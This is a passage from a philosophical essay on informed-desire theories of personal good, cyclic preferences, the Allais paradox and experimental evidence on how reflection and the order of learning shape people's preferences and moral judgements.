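The other reply is to require less information. Norlin (1995), reviewing a related article by Connie Rosati, suggests counting a person as fully informed when she knows everything she is capable of knowing. Brandt had required only the evidence available in her day. Loeb objects that Brandt's limit makes a person's good depend on the state of science. A contented smoker in 1900 had no evidence about lung cancer to consider, but smoking was still bad for him.

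### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, shares Sobel's doubts about whether such an advisor is possible, but she also asks why anyone should care what the advisor wants. Norlin illustrates the point with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self needs empathy, which the woman lacks, to understand how this feels to them. The informed self may then want her to be gentler, but the woman may not care, just as someone who hates chocolate would not care that a chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to order the cake. Murphy compares the worry to one that critics raised about John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from an imaginary agreement. They asked why people should be bound by an agreement they never made.

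Rosati does not take this as far as she could. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to seek it. Beaulieu replies to her in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the blunt woman would like to be a good friend, learning what her friends feel gives her a reason in her own terms, even before she can share their feelings. If she has no such ideal, the reply fails for her, and it is hard to see what else would connect the advice to her.

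The gap between the two selves is wider than this example suggests, because the blunt woman's advisor has gained only one capacity. To know what all her possible lives were like, Nora would need a far larger memory than any human has, and probably concepts that the actual Nora could not learn. This informed Nora might want things for the actual Nora that she could not explain to her. Sobel also raised the possibility that she would see her actual self as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. Nobody would conclude that death was therefore good for Nora, yet the judgment would satisfy Railton's formula. The only ways to rule it out are to require that the informed Nora have goodwill, which brings back Shemmer's circle, or to limit her information before she becomes so strange.

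In practice, people stop before they have full information. They talk to someone who has had the job, or spend a week in the town before they move. But a subjectivist who stops there needs a reason for choosing that point, and Enoch doubts that she has a reason to appeal to better-informed preferences at all.

### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's answer

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch presents subjectivists with a dilemma. Basing a person's good on her actual desires has a clear motive, since it connects her good directly to her as she is, but it gives wrong answers about drugs and sweethearts. Using improved desires instead gives better answers but removes that motive. Enoch explains why by comparison with a watch, which has to work well because it tracks a time that doesn't depend on it, whereas desires that determine a person's good have nothing independent to track.

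Enoch considers other reasons that defenders of idealizing might give. They might say that it gives the right results, but many possible theories could do that, and Enoch wants a reason besides the results. They might also point out that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes something to subjectivists who admit that they are revising ordinary thought about value instead of describing it. Sobel remarks that several leading defenders of informed desires had presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

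Sobel's own answer is that the facts subjectivists want to get right are about options and contain no values. If the woman in his example wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him, her desire is in a sense not for the marriage she would get. Accurate information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, which matters for a theory that bases a person's good on what she wants. He also denies that subjectivists start out committed to actual desires, since people can welcome a good that they did not want beforehand. He doubts that anybody adopted the full-information condition to get answers they already favoured, since it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

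Sobel seems to have the stronger argument on the central point, but his answer supports requiring much less than full information. On his answer, Nora has a reason to find out what teaching is like before she compares it with surgery, but not what being a nun is like unless she is considering the convent. She would then still recognize herself, and much of the argument from strangeness would not apply. The problem of the first kiss would remain. In 2009 Sobel still listed it among the serious criticisms of informed-desire accounts, though he called those accounts the most plausible available.

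### Doing without idealization, or changing it

Some subjectivists think they can handle the mistaken desires without an imaginary advisor. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, relies on what a person actually wants for its own sake. If the woman is disappointed in her marriage, this is a sign that she never wanted that marriage for its own sake, and that she did not get what she did want, perhaps a happy life with someone. Enoch answers that Hubin also needs a reason for counting some actual desires and ignoring others.

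In a 2019 paper, Eden Lin argues that whether something is good for a person depends on their actual attitudes in the life where they have it. A man who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, but in the life where he eats it, he likes it, so it is good for him in that life. There is no need to ask what he would want with better information. The view is less convincing when the option itself produces the liking, as a drug can, because a person who takes the drug actually has the favourable attitude in that life.

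Dale Dorsey, by contrast, holds that subjectivism does require idealization. In his 2017 paper, he idealizes the person's own evaluative outlook, which must be coherent and complete, rather than her knowledge of the facts, as is usual. This fits the idea that her good should come from her own point of view, since someone with a muddled point of view may not yet favour anything in particular. It also makes the result depend on how someone with conflicting values becomes coherent, and there may be more than one way to do that.

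### Which mistakes the facts correct

Information works best at correcting mistakes about means, such as Ahmed's about when to leave for his train. It can also correct a mistaken idea of what an option is like. Nora may picture teaching as talk about interesting cases and find, after two weeks, that most of the work is marking. She had wanted to teach for its own sake, and the facts change that desire, but only because it was a desire for the job she had imagined.

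Her father's scheme gave her one mistake of this sort. The cello teacher's silence led her to believe that she played badly, and an honest opinion of her playing could correct that. The warmth at dinner whenever she talked about hospitals also left her with a liking for medicine, which is not a false belief. If the liking survives everything she learns about surgery and about her father, there are no more facts that could count against it on a full-information account.

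The same is true when her ends conflict. Suppose Nora has a perfect forecast of both jobs. She knows how a long operation feels when it goes well, how often it goes badly, and the pleasure of watching a student tie a first good knot. She wants to be excellent at something difficult and close to the people around her, but there are not enough hours in the week for both. Even with a perfect forecast, she still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

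## What reflection does to preferences that conflict

If Nora weighed craft against closeness the same way every time, she could rank any set of jobs, even if she disliked the result. But many people compare their options carefully and still end up with preferences that fit no ranking. Carlsmith's example is Francene, a traveller who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.

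### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose Francene prefers Los Angeles to New York, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and New York to San Francisco. She holds a ticket to New York and will pay 20 dollars to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. A dealer can trade her a ticket to Los Angeles, then one to San Francisco, then one to New York, collecting 20 dollars each time. She ends up with the ticket she started with and 60 dollars less. Ten rounds would cost her 600 dollars. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, and it is the usual argument for considering cyclic preferences a defect.

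The argument is weaker than it looks, because it needs a customer who doesn't see where the trades lead. Francene could refuse the third exchange because it would bring her back to where she began. She would be acting against one of her preferences, and she would already have lost 40 dollars, but she would still have all three preferences, since she can decide how to deal with dealers without ranking the cities.

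Suppose, though, that she wants to get rid of the cycle. Carlsmith imagines that on reflection she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last. She can reach that ranking by reversing only her preference for Los Angeles over New York, but reversing either of the other two preferences would remove the cycle equally well.

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
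| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each repair keeps two of her original preferences and leads to a different city. If she reversed two preferences instead, she could reach any of the three remaining rankings. So requiring coherence rules out the cycle but doesn't favour any city. She also can't avoid the problem by comparing two cities and then comparing the winner with the third, because the city she adds last always wins.

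Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, make the same point about a person whose choices among x, y and z form a cycle. To know which preference to correct, someone must find a mistake in how she formed that particular preference. Sometimes there is one; Francene, for example, may have thought that the Los Angeles price included a hotel. If she has made no such mistake, she could give up whichever preference she feels least strongly. That seems sensible, but it requires a further principle about strength of preference, and it only helps if she can measure how strong her preferences are.

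### Savage changes his mind

During a lunch break at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles. Savage's choices violated the theory of rational choice he had come to present. In the version he later published, a lottery has a hundred tickets and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
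|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Half a million for certain is hard to give up, while a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a person's choice should not depend on outcomes she will get whichever option she picks, so he should have preferred either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

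He decided that he preferred Gamble 3 after all, and wrote that in reversing himself he had "corrected an error". The principle alone did not determine which preference he should change, since switching to Gamble 2 would also have satisfied it. He decided by asking himself a new question, whether he would exchange a gift of half a million for ten chances in eleven of winning two and a half million. He would not, and he applied that answer to both pairs.

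Dietrich and colleagues think this is a real example of someone reasoning his way to coherence. It avoids an objection from the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that people can reach coherence by starting from a belief about what rationality requires. Francene may be convinced that her preferences ought to form a ranking and still have no idea which ranking to adopt. Savage, by contrast, asked himself a further question about what he preferred and was able to answer it.

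But Savage's question leaves out 89 of the tickets, which is justified only if the sure-thing principle is correct. Someone who likes Gamble 1 because every ticket wins would say that he had removed what made it attractive. Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa drew on this kind of episode for a definition, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, on which a person's behaviour is rational if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. This is very close to reflective endorsement, and it makes the standing of Savage's principle depend on what people do after they hear the case for it. A person also counts as rational under this definition if she keeps her choices because she did not understand the explanation. Mongin (2019) would avoid that by giving special weight to subjects whose reflective judgements identify them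 as rational. He argues that when such people endorse a rule, they give it a normative warrant. But the experimenter then needs a way to identify them without already assuming the rule.

### What people do when they see the conflict

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then showed each person an argument against their choice. Violating Savage's principle was still the most common pattern when the participants chose again. In a second experiment, described in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more compelling, but most then followed the principle in Allais's problem.

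These choices were hypothetical and the first sample was tiny. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two approaches that economists have taken more recently. One, which Humphrey and Kruse advocate, confronts participants directly. In an experiment of this kind in Osnabrück, 147 people made choices for real money. At first 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of those changed their minds after reading the case for it. The other 87 read Allais's case against the principle, and 33 of them switched to violating it, so the number of violators rose from 60 to 61. Many participants were open to persuasion, but each had read only the case against what they had just done. The initial violations did not clearly favour Allais's pattern, but 50 of the 61 final ones followed it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that violations are just slips that people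 correct once they pay attention.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took the other approach and asked about the rules first. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. For each of six standard rules, including transitivity (someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C), participants decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. Coloured circles represented the options, which were lotteries with prizes of up to 30 dollars. About 85 per cent accepted the standard rules. To catch people who would agree to anything, the economists also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10 per cent accepted those. One of these opposites prescribed a cycle of choices like Francene's.

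Participants then chose between actual lotteries, and those who had adopted a rule violated it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each violated rule beside the choices that violated it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

| Rule adopted and then broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule only | Left the conflict | Other changes |
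|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity alone (41 conflicts) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Most people who broke transitivity evidently thought their choices were the mistake. The overall figures are also good evidence that people care about some of these rules, since they were much more willing to abandon the opposite ones. But in a fifth of conflicts with an opposite rule, participants changed their choices to fit the rule, even though Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed it to be unappealing. Some of the revision must therefore come from a habit of following rules after accepting them.

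Their online study of 500 people increases this worry. It tested only the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's principle, and the axiom's opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. These are only correlations, and online participants are less attentive. Still, if people changed their choices because they had understood the axiom, one would expect the higher scorers to do so more.

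Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students imaginary investment choices that would determine their retirement income, and presented the same gambles in several ways, for example as a two-stage tree and as a simple list of odds. When a student's answers differed between presentations, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently, but did not ask the student to adopt a rule. They also asked this question about answers that already agreed, to check whether the question itself prompted students to change their answers.

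The question alone had little effect on the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They changed answers that already agreed only 1.9 per cent of the time, but made conflicting answers consistent 46 per cent of the time. When their choices formed a cycle and they were invited to rank the options, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. By the end, the share of possible cycles that appeared in their choices had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Yet before choosing anything, more than half had said they could imagine having a cyclic preference like Francene's about some things.

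Some conflicts survived reflection. When students left inconsistent answers unchanged, they said 57 per cent of the time that the situations were different enough to justify different choices. One inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes chose differently between two investments if they had first turned down a safe one, and the rate was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end.

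The students' explanations for revising their answers don't show whether they had uncovered existing preferences or formed new ones. They said 46 per cent of the time that their first choice was a mistake, and 38 per cent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as endorsing the rule because, in their view, the second suggests that the student had come to understand her preference better. It could equally mean that she had formed a new one.

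Students' choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time before any reconsideration and 72.2 per cent afterwards. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and Benjamin and colleagues take it as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. Most students also faced different sums of money in the second session, which lowered the agreement. For those who faced the same sums, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Even so, students removed most of their cycles without coming much closer to the answers they would give a few weeks later. One would expect this if some of them, like Francene, had several repairs available and took whichever appealed that day.

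### Orderly prices with an arbitrary start

Preferences can also be coherent and still rest on something arbitrary. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying sound and asked whether they would listen to it again for a certain payment. Participants knew that the amount came from the first three digits of their social security number (356 became $3.56). They then stated the least they would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time, knowing that they might actually have to listen, for real money. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than people with numbers below it.

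Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness" because people asked for more money to listen to longer noises, but the price they started from was arbitrary. Sugden imagines Alan, whose social security number begins with 204 and who asks for $3.55, and Betty, whose number begins with 835 and who asks for $5.76. Neither has made an obvious mistake. If Alan reviewed all his prices, he would find them consistent and could sincerely endorse them. He would have to compare his prices with those of Betty and many others to discover that his social security number had influenced his.

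The proposal that Francene should give up her weakest preference is weakened because the amount she would pay to satisfy each preference may depend on a number she happened to see beforehand. For example, if she would pay 50 dollars to move from San Francisco to New York but only 5 to move from New York to Los Angeles, she would drop the second preference under this proposal, even though the difference may be partly due to that number.

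On the evidence reading of endorsement, the experiment shows that coherence is poor evidence that a valuation is correct. On a constitutive reading, one can say that the noise costs Alan exactly $3.55 because he thinks it does, and that it would have cost him more if he had been born with another number. Sugden is not troubled by the arbitrariness itself. He argues that if reason does not require one particular price, a price that depends on an irrelevant number is not contrary to reason. He calls such preferences "arational".

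### Looking for a rational agent inside

Economists who judge policies by what people prefer have to decide which of people's choices to count. Bernheim and Rangel set aside clear mistakes, then count one option as better for a person than another if, roughly, she never picks the second when she could have had the first. Suppose none of Francene's three choices is a clear mistake, and that she picks New York when all three cities are available. New York then counts as better than San Francisco, and San Francisco as better than Los Angeles. New York and Los Angeles are left unranked, because she has picked each when the other was available.

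The method therefore breaks the cycle without supposing that Francene has a hidden ranking, but it relies on one more choice. If she had picked Los Angeles from the three cities, it would have come out ahead instead. Someone also has to decide which choices are mistakes, because the cycle alone doesn't show this.

Other behavioural economists go further and try to work out what people would choose without error. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein attribute bad decisions to a lack of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. They want policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves", which suggests that people would have coherent preferences if these errors were removed. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this treats people as rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells, and that nobody has shown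 that such an agent exists. Dietrich and colleagues agree, and add that economists who rely on these latent preferences have generally not explained the error-free reasoning that would produce them.

In an example from his earlier paper, Sugden goes into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and sees a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweetness, and he can't tell which consideration is stronger. He buys a drink. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have seen them and walked past. It is hard to say what error a more rational Sugden would have corrected, since he knew that he was thirsty and that the drink was sweet. Removing the shelf's influence might reveal a firm preference, or it might leave him undecided.

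According to Benjamin and colleagues, Hausman thinks that a claim about someone's purified preference need not describe anything in her head. It can be an account of what matters most to her, which she can confirm or dispute. This view offers a reply to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden because it removes the need for an inner agent. It also fits what the Cornell students did when they looked at their conflicting answers and corrected some of them. But it gives most of the authority to what the person says when shown the account, and Francene might confirm any of three accounts.

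Sugden's alternative is to stop looking for considered preferences, meaning preferences that are coherent and stay the same under experience and reflection. He values being able to act on his desires as they come, however unstable they are, and he finds that *this* judgement does survive reflection. That freedom is reasonable for a shopper to want, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to give up surgery. She wants to know what would be good for her and has probably never doubted that she is free to choose.

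### Errors that leave no trace

Watching a person's choices, even for a long time, may not separate her preferences from her errors. Suppose Francene always takes coffee when a waiter offers her coffee or tea. She may prefer coffee and choose well, prefer tea and reliably choose badly, or have no preference and be following a habit. All three explanations predict that she takes coffee every time, so observing more of her choices would not show which is correct.

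In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result, that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, provided one assumes suitable errors. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify a person's preferences. If u scores each option by how much Francene wants it, then the best option by u is the worst by −u. "She wants u and always picks the best" and "she wants −u and always picks the worst" are therefore almost equally simple, and they predict the same behaviour.

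People dismiss the second explanation because they already assume that someone who smiles at her coffee probably likes it, and that someone who says on reflection "I shouldn't have done that" is probably reporting a mistake. But her saying so is also behaviour, and it counts against the original choice only if her considered statements usually express what she wants. An economist who uses people's reflective judgements to identify their errors has already assumed that those judgements have some authority. That assumption may be a good one, but the economist's results can't be evidence for it.

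### A defect, or a response to several values

The money pump, the fact that some people correct their cycles as soon as they see them, and the common view that "better for her" cannot be cyclic all suggest that a cycle in someone's preferences is a fault. Sugden thinks it plausible that the idea of value itself requires transitivity, but he treats whether somebody's preferences are transitive as a question about her psychology.

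But a cycle can also come from caring about several things at once. Suppose Francene wants museums, scenery and good weather, and ranks the cities like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | New York | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Scenery | San Francisco | Los Angeles | New York |
| Weather | Los Angeles | New York | San Francisco |

If she prefers whichever city is better on more of the three criteria, she prefers New York to San Francisco for its museums and weather, San Francisco to Los Angeles for its museums and scenery, and Los Angeles to New York for its scenery and weather. She has a good reason for each preference and has made no factual error, but her preferences still form the original cycle.

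Counting wins is crude because it ignores how much better one city's museums are than another's. If Francene scored the cities on each consideration and gave each consideration a fixed weight, the cycle would disappear. Some people who try this find that they do have weights, much as Savage found that he had a view about the half million, but others may not. There may be no fact about how much sunshine makes up for a lost museum, and if Francene invents a figure to satisfy a critic, she learns nothing from it about what she cares about.

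Another defence is to describe the options more finely. In Sugden's example, Tom would take an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. If "an apple when the alternative is a pear" counts as a different option from "an apple when the alternative is an orange", his preferences are no longer cyclic. Anyone could excuse any cycle this way, so Sugden wants an explanation of why the alternative matters from Tom's own point of view. It is hard to think of one for fruit. The Cornell students who had first turned down a safe investment could at least give the reason that losing money feels different when one has given up a guaranteed income.

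If there is no such reason, it seems better for Francene to admit she has no complete ranking than to insist on the cycle. She can then choose Los Angeles, keep the ticket and refuse the dealer's offers, without pretending Los Angeles had been the best city for her all along. A critic who says she must have a ranking should give some reason to think one exists.

Nora might be in the same position. Suppose she adds a village practice to surgery and teaching, and compares all three for difficulty, company and free time. She might find a way to weight these factors that she recognizes as her own. If she doesn't, she can still choose surgery and stand by it, but her approval will then reflect that decision and won't be evidence that surgery was already the best of the three for her.

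## Whether the order of learning changes the result

If Nora settles on weights for difficulty, company and free time, they may depend on which job she looked into first. Reflection is path dependent when meeting the same facts, questions or experiences in a different order would lead a person to a different conclusion. She may stand by her conclusion firmly, but she might have stood by the opposite one just as firmly if the order had been different.

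### When order makes no difference

For one kind of reasoner the order never matters. Suppose Nora wants to know whether she would be happier teaching than operating. Call this hypothesis H, and suppose she starts out thinking it as likely as not. She then learns that a former colleague who moved to teaching is glad she did (E), and that her own trial lesson went badly (F). Nora updates by Bayesian conditioning. When she learns something for certain, she rules out every possibility that conflicts with it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. After learning E, her probability for H is

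P_E(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

and after learning F as well it is

P_E(H and F) / P_E(F) = P(H and E and F) / P(E and F).

Swapping E and F leaves the last expression unchanged, so she would reach the same probability by learning F first. Suppose the colleague's report is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, and the bad lesson is half as likely if H is true as if it is false. Suppose also that, given whether H is true, neither changes the probability of the other. If she starts at 50 per cent and learns of the report first, her probability rises to 75 per cent, then falls to 60 after the lesson. If the lesson comes first, her probability falls to 33 per cent, then rises to 60 after the report.

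This result assumes that the learner starts with one coherent set of probabilities, under which E and F could both be true. She must learn the same two things in either order, so the order itself must not tell her anything. She must also learn them for certain. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, the order can matter. If one glance in poor light makes someone 70 per cent sure that a cloth is green and a second glance makes her 40 per cent sure, she ends at 40, but if the glances are reversed, she ends at 70. Finally, the learner must find out both facts. If Nora gives up on teaching after a bad first lesson, she may never ask the colleague.

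Even then, the formula covers only beliefs. She will make the same choice in the end only if she also values the same things.

Most people seem to come close to this standard in simple cases. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess which of two hidden states was the true one. They saw four signals, one at a time, and reported a new belief after each. Each signal was correct with a known probability, which was 60 or 80 per cent in the main versions. If three signals point one way and one points the other, someone who started at even odds should end up 69 per cent sure with the weaker signals and 94 per cent sure with the stronger, regardless of the order. The position of the conflicting signal made almost no difference for most participants. But when it came last, a quarter to a third of them ended up 25 to 57 percentage points less confident in the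 better-supported state, mainly because they switched to the other one.

That is plainly a mistake, because the problem has a right answer. But Sarnoff also found a more widespread effect. Even participants who were not sensitive to order were affected by how they got their information. Their beliefs were more extreme, by as much as 15 points, when they had built up their opinion signal by signal than when they were given the same opinion ready-made and then saw one more signal.

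### Conflicting opinions and the question that comes first

Bayesian conditioning assumes that a person's opinions are coherent at the start. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, describe someone whose opinions conflict without her noticing. In their model, which builds on earlier work by List, she considers propositions one at a time. She has an initial disposition on each, the view she would take if she considered it alone. If the propositions she has already accepted settle the new one, she accepts what they imply, whatever her disposition; otherwise she follows her disposition. She never revises an earlier judgment. Gold and List call this a modus ponens decision process.

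Suppose Nora is disposed to accept all three of these:

- p: My aunt needs more of my time than surgery leaves me.
- If p then q: If she does, I should leave surgery.
- Not q: I should not leave surgery.

Any two of them are consistent, but the three together are not. What she ends up thinking depends on which she considers last.

| Considered first, in either order | Considered last | Where she ends up |
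|---|---|---|
| p; if p then q | whether q | She should leave surgery |
| p; not q | if p then q | She should stay, and her aunt's need does not oblige her to leave |
| if p then q; not q | p | She should stay, and her aunt does not need that much of her time |

She leaves surgery in two of the six possible orders and stays in the other four. In the last row, she changes her mind about a matter of fact because of what she wants to do. Gold and List treat whether people reason this way as an empirical question and do not rule it out.

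Their theorem states that a modus ponens process is path dependent about a proposition if and only if the person's dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* about it. This means that some things she is disposed to accept, consistent among themselves, imply the proposition, while others, also consistent among themselves, imply its negation. A second version covers people who have an opinion on every question and never accept both a proposition and its negation. For them, path dependence about a proposition occurs exactly when they accept premises that imply it, or imply its negation, without accepting the conclusion. Nora does this when she accepts p and "if p then q" but not q.

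The theorem implies that changing the order of questions cannot lead someone with consistent opinions to opposite verdicts. For everyone else, it shows only that two orders leading to opposite verdicts exist, and something must still lead the person to take one of them. Gold and List suggest that wording can do this, and they apply the idea to a problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease would kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the description mentioned the people who would be saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When it mentioned the people who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Perhaps people are disposed to think both that it is not worth risking that nobody is saved and that it is unacceptable to consign anyone to certain death. These thoughts imply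 opposite choices, and people may stop thinking once they have made a choice based on the one that the wording suggests.

When Nora sees that she is about to conclude that she should leave surgery, she can sensibly go back and reconsider whether her aunt needs her so much. But if she always keeps her newest opinion and revises the older ones, the order in which she formed them can still affect the result. She could instead consider all three propositions together and decide which to give up. Then the order need not matter, but she needs a reason for her choice, as Francene did when any of three repairs would have removed her cycle.

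### Experiences that move the weights

Order can also matter for someone who is consistent at every moment, if her experiences change what she cares about. Ines plans to spend one year at an art school and one year in a business. She gives art a weight of w, which starts at 0.5, and business a weight of 1 − w. The art year moves w halfway to 1, and the business year halves it. She ends with w at 0.375 if the art year comes first and at 0.625 if the business year does.

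- Art first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375
- Business first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Afterwards she has to choose between life as a painter, which offers her 9 points of art and 3 of business, and life as a company founder, which offers 3 of art and 9 of business. For each life, she multiplies the art and business points by their weights and adds the results.

| | Painter | Founder |
|---|---|---|
| After art first, then business | 5.25 | 6.75 |
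| After business first, then art | 6.75 | 5.25 |

Ines has had the same two years in both cases, but she prefers a different life in each. She need not have made any mistake about painting or companies, and her opinions contain no contradiction. This resembles Sobel's difficulty about living several lives in series, though it can arise without Ines living whole lives.

The order of learning does not always matter when values change. If the art year added 0.1 to Ines's weight and the business year subtracted 0.1, she would end at 0.5 either way. Order also made no difference in Nora's calculation about teaching, because each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by a fixed factor. It matters for Ines because how much each year changes her weight depends on what her weight is when the year begins. For example, someone who cares little about art learns the most from the art year.

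More experience would not necessarily help. If Ines kept alternating between art and business for the rest of her life, her original weight would gradually stop mattering, but her weight would approach 2/3 after each spell of art and 1/3 after each spell of business. Whether she favored art at the end of her life would therefore depend on which she did last.

The order of learning can matter in ordinary lives too, though real experience doesn't follow such neat rules. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics who is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have read Seneca ten years later and found him boring.

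### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Training in reflection does not seem to protect professional philosophers from order effects, even on problems they know well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, using versions of a well-known problem in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man in front of it. When Switch came first, 54 per cent of the philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 73 per cent when Push came first. The effect was about the same size in the other groups.

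The order seemed to affect philosophers' principles too. The doctrine of double effect, a standard defence of a distinction between Push and Switch, holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of scenarios favoured the same response, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel concluded that the order had influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and that they had then picked a principle to justify their judgements.

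Part of this result did not hold up in a later study. If it had, it would be striking evidence against reflective endorsement, since people would be approving of a general principle because of something they would surely call irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time 59 per cent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing the other scenario first, a difference well within chance. The new study differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in the condition most like the original, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does make that finding unwise to rely on.

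The effect on judgements about cases was much more robust. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone saw Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which the bystander uses a lever to drop someone into the boxcar's path.

| Scenario | Average rating when seen first | When seen second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
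| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The order of the cases affected judgements about Switch most. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 per cent when Switch came first to 45 per cent when Push came first. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, including philosophers who knew the problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share rose from 26 to 56 per cent, a larger shift than among other philosophers, although the difference could be due to chance.

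The instructions told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first scenario, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection made them judge Push and Drop more harshly and made them less likely to rate their two scenarios the same (39 per cent did, against 54 per cent of the others), but the order of the scenarios influenced them just as much. The same was true of a version of the disease problem, on which 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the first description mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when it mentioned people saved.

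People's answers to an online questionnaire after a minute and a half of reflection don't show that longer reflection, such as a month off, would be useless. The findings about prior opinion are harder to dismiss, because many of these philosophers had presumably thought about the boxcar case for much longer, and this did not make their answers more stable.

Gold and List's model offers a partial explanation. Many people are disposed to think that pushing the man is wrong, that diverting the boxcar is acceptable, and that the two acts do not differ in any way that matters. Someone who condemns pushing and then notices the similarity will also condemn diverting. Someone who has already approved of diverting and condemned pushing will instead deny that the acts are similar. The model does not explain why hardly anybody starts by approving of diverting and then approves of pushing. Apparently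 some dispositions are much harder to overrule than others.

A reader suggested telling people about the effect and letting them answer again. Schwitzgebel thought this might help but might also make things worse, since the wish to be consistent is probably part of the cause. He added that answers could become stable without becoming right.

### Correcting for order

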